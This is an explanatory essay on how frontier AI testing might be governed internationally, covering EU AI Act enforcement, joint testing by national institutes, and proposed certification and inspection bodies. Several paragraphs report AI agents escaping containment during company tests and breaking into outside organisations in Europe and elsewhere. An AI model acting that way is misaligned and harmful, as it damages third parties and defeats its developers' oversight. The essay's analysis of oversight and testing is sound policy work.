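Article 88 of the EU's AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the duties of providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission must assign this work to its AI Office. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants, and can ask the Commission to use its powers if they need help with the underlying model.

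One company often makes both an AI model and the system built on it. The AI Office has been solely responsible for such systems since 27 July 2026, when an amending law called the Digital Omnibus took effect, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The office therefore oversees ChatGPT as well as the OpenAI models behind it.

The member states gave the EU the power to set duties, judge compliance and act on breaches, while developers continued to design and run the tests. Providers must tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Commission can also run its own evaluation as a reserve power.

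Officials and analysts disagree about whether developers must bring in outside testers. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that developers of very capable models are obliged to use external experts, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). CSIS found no such requirement in the text of the Act. The voluntary Code of Practice probably explains the difference. It asks signatories to use independent evaluators, with some exceptions, and most of the relevant providers have signed it. A company that has not signed could contest the duty.

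Member states gave up little that they were already doing, since none had its own law on testing frontier models. This made the transfer much easier than in banking, where national supervisors had staff, powers and local banks to protect. The transfer followed set dates, with providers' duties beginning on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. In between, the AI Office collected information and held compliance meetings with providers. This advisory phase was useful, although officials learn less about testing from meetings than they would from running tests.

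### What the Commission has done with its powers

The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model, require a provider to reduce a risk, and have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million, a far more serious threat than the EU markets authority's first fine on a rating agency, which was €30,000.

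The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, in force since 10 August, sets out how providers must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how a company can see the file and answer preliminary findings. According to the law firm Sorainen, access can be through an API, a software interface for sending a model questions and receiving its answers. That would suit many routine tests, but for the most serious risks the Commission would need to use its right under Article 92 to ask for other means of access as well.

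A panel of 60 independent experts can press a reluctant Commission to examine a model. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that a simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, which can lead to an information request, an evaluation or a decision to put the model under the stricter duties. The Commission still decides whether to act on the alert.

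The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, and Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* to 29 August. One set, sent to providers of advanced models, covered security, external evaluation and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data, so the AI Office asked most of the companies it contacted about copyright and transparency rather than dangerous capabilities.

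The Office also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that broke into outside organisations during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 6 November, it sent them more questions, including how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes don't know what their agents are doing.

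These incidents may fall outside the Act, because the agents escaped while companies were testing them and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing. A Commission official, quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, said the rules don't apply during testing but do apply if the model escapes and affects the EU market. Under that reading, the Commission gains authority over a dangerous test only after containment has failed. If the courts reject it, the Commission may have no authority even after an escape.

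By late November, the Commission had publicly used only its power to ask questions. An open letter to EU leaders, described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), called on the Commission to go further where necessary, up to imposing fines and ordering removal from the market. The signatories also wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify companies' claims about computing power and test results, because the most demanding duties depend on what providers report about themselves.

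Staffing will limit how much the EU AI Office can verify. Pour Demain, a think tank that helped write the letter, recommends at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission plans 40 new positions, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. The EU has shown that a supranational body can hold legal authority over frontier models, but not yet that it can test them well.

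### Shared methods and joint tests

National testing institutes can cooperate without giving up any authority. In 2024, ten countries and the EU formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its name has since changed to refer to measurement and evaluation instead of safety.

The network's first joint exercise, in November 2024, tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when summarising text. Its main purpose was to find out how different institutes could run the same test.

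In the second exercise, institutes tested two models with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Kiswahili and Telugu. According to the network's *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, the strength of the models' safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and the reliability of automated scoring compared with human reviewers also varied. An institute that tested only in English could therefore pass a model that gives harmful help in another language.

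A third exercise tested AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cyberattacks. The participants focused on problems with the testing methods rather than on the models' scores, because agent testing was still new.

These exercises mostly used models that anyone could download or tasks that were already public, so nobody had to share confidential material. The American and British institutes went further when they tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in December 2024. The American team reported that o1 solved 45% of 40 cyber challenges, compared with 35% for the best earlier model it tested. Neither testing nor the release decision moved to an international body, since each institute ran its own tests and OpenAI decided when to release the model, but two governments did examine the same unreleased model with different methods.

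Belfield expected the network to grow stronger, with institutes sharing data, specialising in different risks and agreeing on the best way to run each test. Governments would then write those methods into national law. He also relied on the regular AI summits to set common thresholds, but that part of the plan has gone badly. According to CSIS, the summits turned from safety towards investment and adoption, with the 2025 meeting in Paris renamed the AI Action Summit and the 2026 one in India the AI Impact Summit.

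### Certifying countries

Robert Trager and colleagues proposed a stronger arrangement in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). An International AI Organization would set minimum standards for national oversight and check whether each country met them. It would certify governments, which would continue to regulate companies.

Suppose the standard required every country with a frontier developer to have an independent regulator, require tests for biological risks before release, and require incident reports within 72 hours. The organisation's auditors would read each country's laws, interview its regulator and look at how officials had handled a sample of models. They would not need any model's weights. The US Environmental Protection Agency reviews state water-permit programmes in much the same way.

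Certified countries could enforce certification by refusing to import products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and by denying those countries specialised chips. Trager and colleagues based their proposal on aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering, where international bodies already assess governments.

Under this design, an international body sets the standard and assesses governments, while each country still tests models itself. States with secrets would find this easier to accept, but it is also easier to satisfy on paper. An auditor of aviation regulators would probably have thought well of the United States in 2017, when the Federal Aviation Administration was approving a design it didn't fully understand. To catch that kind of failure, the international body would have to check whether the national regulator finds dangers, perhaps by giving it trial models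 with hidden abilities.

Trade limits would also be hard to apply to a powerful country, because few governments could afford to stop importing everything that American or Chinese AI had helped produce.

### An inspection agency

Belfield's International AI Agency would monitor companies and their data centres directly. He models it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which sets safeguards and inspects nuclear sites, and also helps countries use nuclear energy. The AI agency would have the same two roles, so countries without frontier developers would get access to AI technology in return for supporting the monitoring.

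The agency would grow out of the national institutes and the summits. Its officials would start by comparing what a company had published with the company's own promises, national law and the findings of outside testers. Later, the agency could confirm remotely how a company was using its chips, without learning what they were computing. Eventually, inspectors might visit the largest data centres, at first to check a random sample of chips for tampering. Governments could also let them run tests there.

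Critics of the nuclear comparison say that governments don't agree about the danger of AI, that software is harder to inspect than uranium, and that the IAEA has failed. Belfield answers that test results can build agreement, that a large training run needs very visible buildings and power supplies, and that most assessments of the IAEA are favourable. His second answer is only partly convincing, because counting chips can reveal a secret training run but can't show whether the resulting model would help someone make a pathogen. His plan also assumes that the most capable models will keep needing enormous computing power.

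Belfield proposes enforcing the agency's standards through a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only to countries that met the standards. The chips go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long, and a few American allies control most of the supply chain. Belfield accepts that the agreement would encourage smuggling and that countries cut off from chips would resent it.

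Canada has proposed a less ambitious body, a "technology stability board". Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the board would evaluate models before release, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. The proposal is based on the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the financial system and makes recommendations. A board of that kind could not require developers to submit their models. On 3 December, Solomon said the board was urgently needed but didn't say whether governments had agreed to create it, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

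| Arrangement | Status | What moves above the nation | Who runs most tests | What gives it force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | In force | Duties, compliance checks and penalties; its own tests in reserve | Developers | Fines and access to the EU market |
| Network of institutes | Operating | Nothing; members share methods | Developers and national institutes | Consent |
| Certification of countries | Proposal | Minimum standards; judging governments | Developers and national regulators | Limits on trade and chips |
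| Inspection agency | Proposal | Standards; judging companies; perhaps some tests later | Developers and national institutes | Access to chips |
| Technology stability board | Proposal | Tests before release, on Solomon's description | Not settled | Not settled |

### What centralization gains and risks

*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020), by Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp, considers whether to build a single international institution by looking at the history of international agreements on other subjects.

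A central body has more political influence than a collection of small ones and is more efficient. Governments can send experts to one place instead of a dozen, which matters most to small countries. A well-designed body can also stop states and companies from taking each question to whichever forum suits them.

The first worry about moving authority to an international body is that it would act slowly. World trade talks show how much time a large membership can add. The 1947 round involved 23 countries and took about seven months, while the round that began in 1986 involved more than 120 and took over seven years. Frontier developers could release several generations of models in that time.

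Central institutions can also fail to adapt when the problem changes. For example, changing a compute threshold written into a treaty might require every member's consent.

The third danger is a shallow agreement. An international body may have to weaken its rules until the most reluctant country accepts them, or keep them strict and have few members. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in September 2026, 20 countries, including Canada, Germany and South Africa, proposed exploring an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The same day, President Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The 20 countries could agree on strict rules for one another, but the companies that worry them most are American.

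Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed institution for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that locking in a bad one might be worse than leaving governance fragmented. They were writing about AI in general. Testing frontier models for a few severe risks is a much narrower subject, so the condition that the issues be coherent is easier to meet. Their warning about lock-in is a reason to start with standards that a technical body can revise without a new treaty.

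### Why countries might agree

The spillovers are even larger between countries than between American states. About 4% of the world's people live in the United States, so if an American rule prevented a disaster that would have harmed everyone in the world equally, about 96% of the benefit would go to people in other countries.

The United States also has many of the developers, so it bears a large share of the cost. If that share were half, an invented figure, the formula used earlier for the states implies that it would choose a rule only 8% as strict as the one best for the world (0.04 divided by 0.5). This exaggerates the problem, because a rich country full of computer networks has more to lose from an AI-driven cyberattack than its population suggests. But the rule would still be too weak, and the summer's incidents fit that conclusion. Agents under test attacked European and Australian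 sites as well as American ones, according to Punto Informatico, and Europeans had no say over how the companies testing the agents contained them.

Governments also hesitate to test thoroughly when a rival might not. Suppose two countries have frontier developers. A country that delays its models for testing prevents harm worth 3 to itself and 3 to the other country, but loses 1. If only one country tests, it loses another 4 by falling behind, and the other gains 4.

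If both countries test, each gains 5. If neither tests, each gets 0. If only one tests, it loses 2 and the other gains 7. Each country therefore does better by skipping testing, whatever the other does, so both skip it and get 0.

An agreement can change this if cheating is likely enough to be caught and the penalty is large enough. With a penalty of 10, such as losing access to chips, each country does better by keeping the agreement if inspectors catch cheating at least one time in five. With a penalty of 3, they would have to catch it two times in three. A larger penalty can make up for weaker inspections, which is why the chip agreement matters so much to Belfield's plan.

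### Secrets, staff and enforcement

The weights of a frontier model are valuable to competitors and foreign armed forces. A government that fears theft by its own citizens is unlikely to send a copy to an agency with staff from many countries. Some tests are also secret. If an international agency used American classified data on pathogens in its tests, foreign staff would learn what the American government knows and which dangers worry it.

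Belfield's own examples show how long such objections can last. The Soviet Union's objections to inspections on its territory obstructed arms control for much of the Cold War. In the 1990s, American drug companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared losing trade secrets. Even the IAEA didn't agree on the model for its modern inspections until 13 years after it was founded.

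Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a rule for scientific publishing that could partly solve the problem of classified safety tests. Where publication would be dangerous, approved reviewers would see the material in confidence at one of several secure institutions. If even that were too risky, the developer could still describe its result but could not use it to claim that a model was below a danger threshold. An international body could adopt the same rule. A government could then keep a classified test secret, but if it let no one check the test, other countries would not have to accept the result.

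Few countries could supply reviewers for a world agency. Britain has a strong institute, but the American one has a small budget and has stopped publishing its assessments. When Solomon argued for a global board in December, he also announced $2 million in new funding for cybersecurity research at Canada's institute. If most of the agency's experts came from two or three governments, other members might see it as an extension of those governments.

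An international agency modeled on the IAEA would have the least power to enforce its rules against the United States and China, where enforcement matters most. The IAEA reports violations to the United Nations Security Council, where both countries have a veto. The European Commission has more power over an American developer than such an agency would, because it can threaten the company's European sales. But that threat works only if the company wants to sell in Europe, and it doesn't cover models the company keeps for its own use.

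### The United States and China

China has frontier developers of its own, so an agency that excluded it would not remove the fear of falling behind. Belfield still thinks an agency of American allies is more likely than one that includes China, because of general hostility, China's anger about chip controls and Western fears of espionage. Such an agency could make its members safer from one another's models, but it would be less able to persuade them to delay a model they thought China was about to match.

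The United States and China have at least started to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after President Trump met Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. In its statement the next day, China called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November.

As announced, the dialogue moves none of the five functions. An incident channel could still prevent a dangerous mistake. If an agent escaped from a Chinese company's test and attacked an American power company, officials in Washington might mistake it for an attack by the Chinese state. A quick, credible explanation through the channel could stop them from retaliating. If both sides also agreed on what counts as an incident and what a report must contain, they would have their first common standard, without either having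 to open its laboratories to outsiders.

The EU is pursuing a wider agreement through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. According to Uuk, it hopes the Democrats' victory in November will make an agreement more likely, though Commission president Ursula von der Leyen has said reaching one will take time.

### Before an international body runs tests

Governments can share a testing standard without showing each other any models. They would have to accept much more to let an international body run the tests, and at least four conditions would have to hold.

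1. **Different laboratories reach the same answer about the same model.** The joint exercises suggest that the methods aren't yet good enough. Suppose three institutes each judge a trial model correctly 80% of the time, independently of one another. All three are right only 51% of the time, but a majority is right about 90% of the time. An international body would therefore do better to combine several institutes' results than to rely on a single laboratory.
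2. **The weights can stay where they are.** Inspectors would have to work in a secure building in the host country and leave with results only. They would also need a reliable way to confirm that the model they tested is the one the company later uses.
3. **The host government lets outsiders check its secret tests.** It might clear a few foreign reviewers, as allies already do for some military work, or accept that other countries will disregard a result nobody else has seen.
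4. **Refusing a test has a cost that the host country can't veto.** Loss of chips or of a large market could work against most countries. Neither would work well against the United States, which designs the leading chips and is itself the largest market.

The fourth condition is the furthest from being met, and technical progress will not bring it closer. Countries that already trust one another could make progress on the first three through practice. The Commission is in the best position to start, because it has a legal right of access and a procedure for appointing independent experts. It could use Article 92 to evaluate one model already on the European market, have experts from several national institutes test it separately in one secure place, and publish how far their results agreed.
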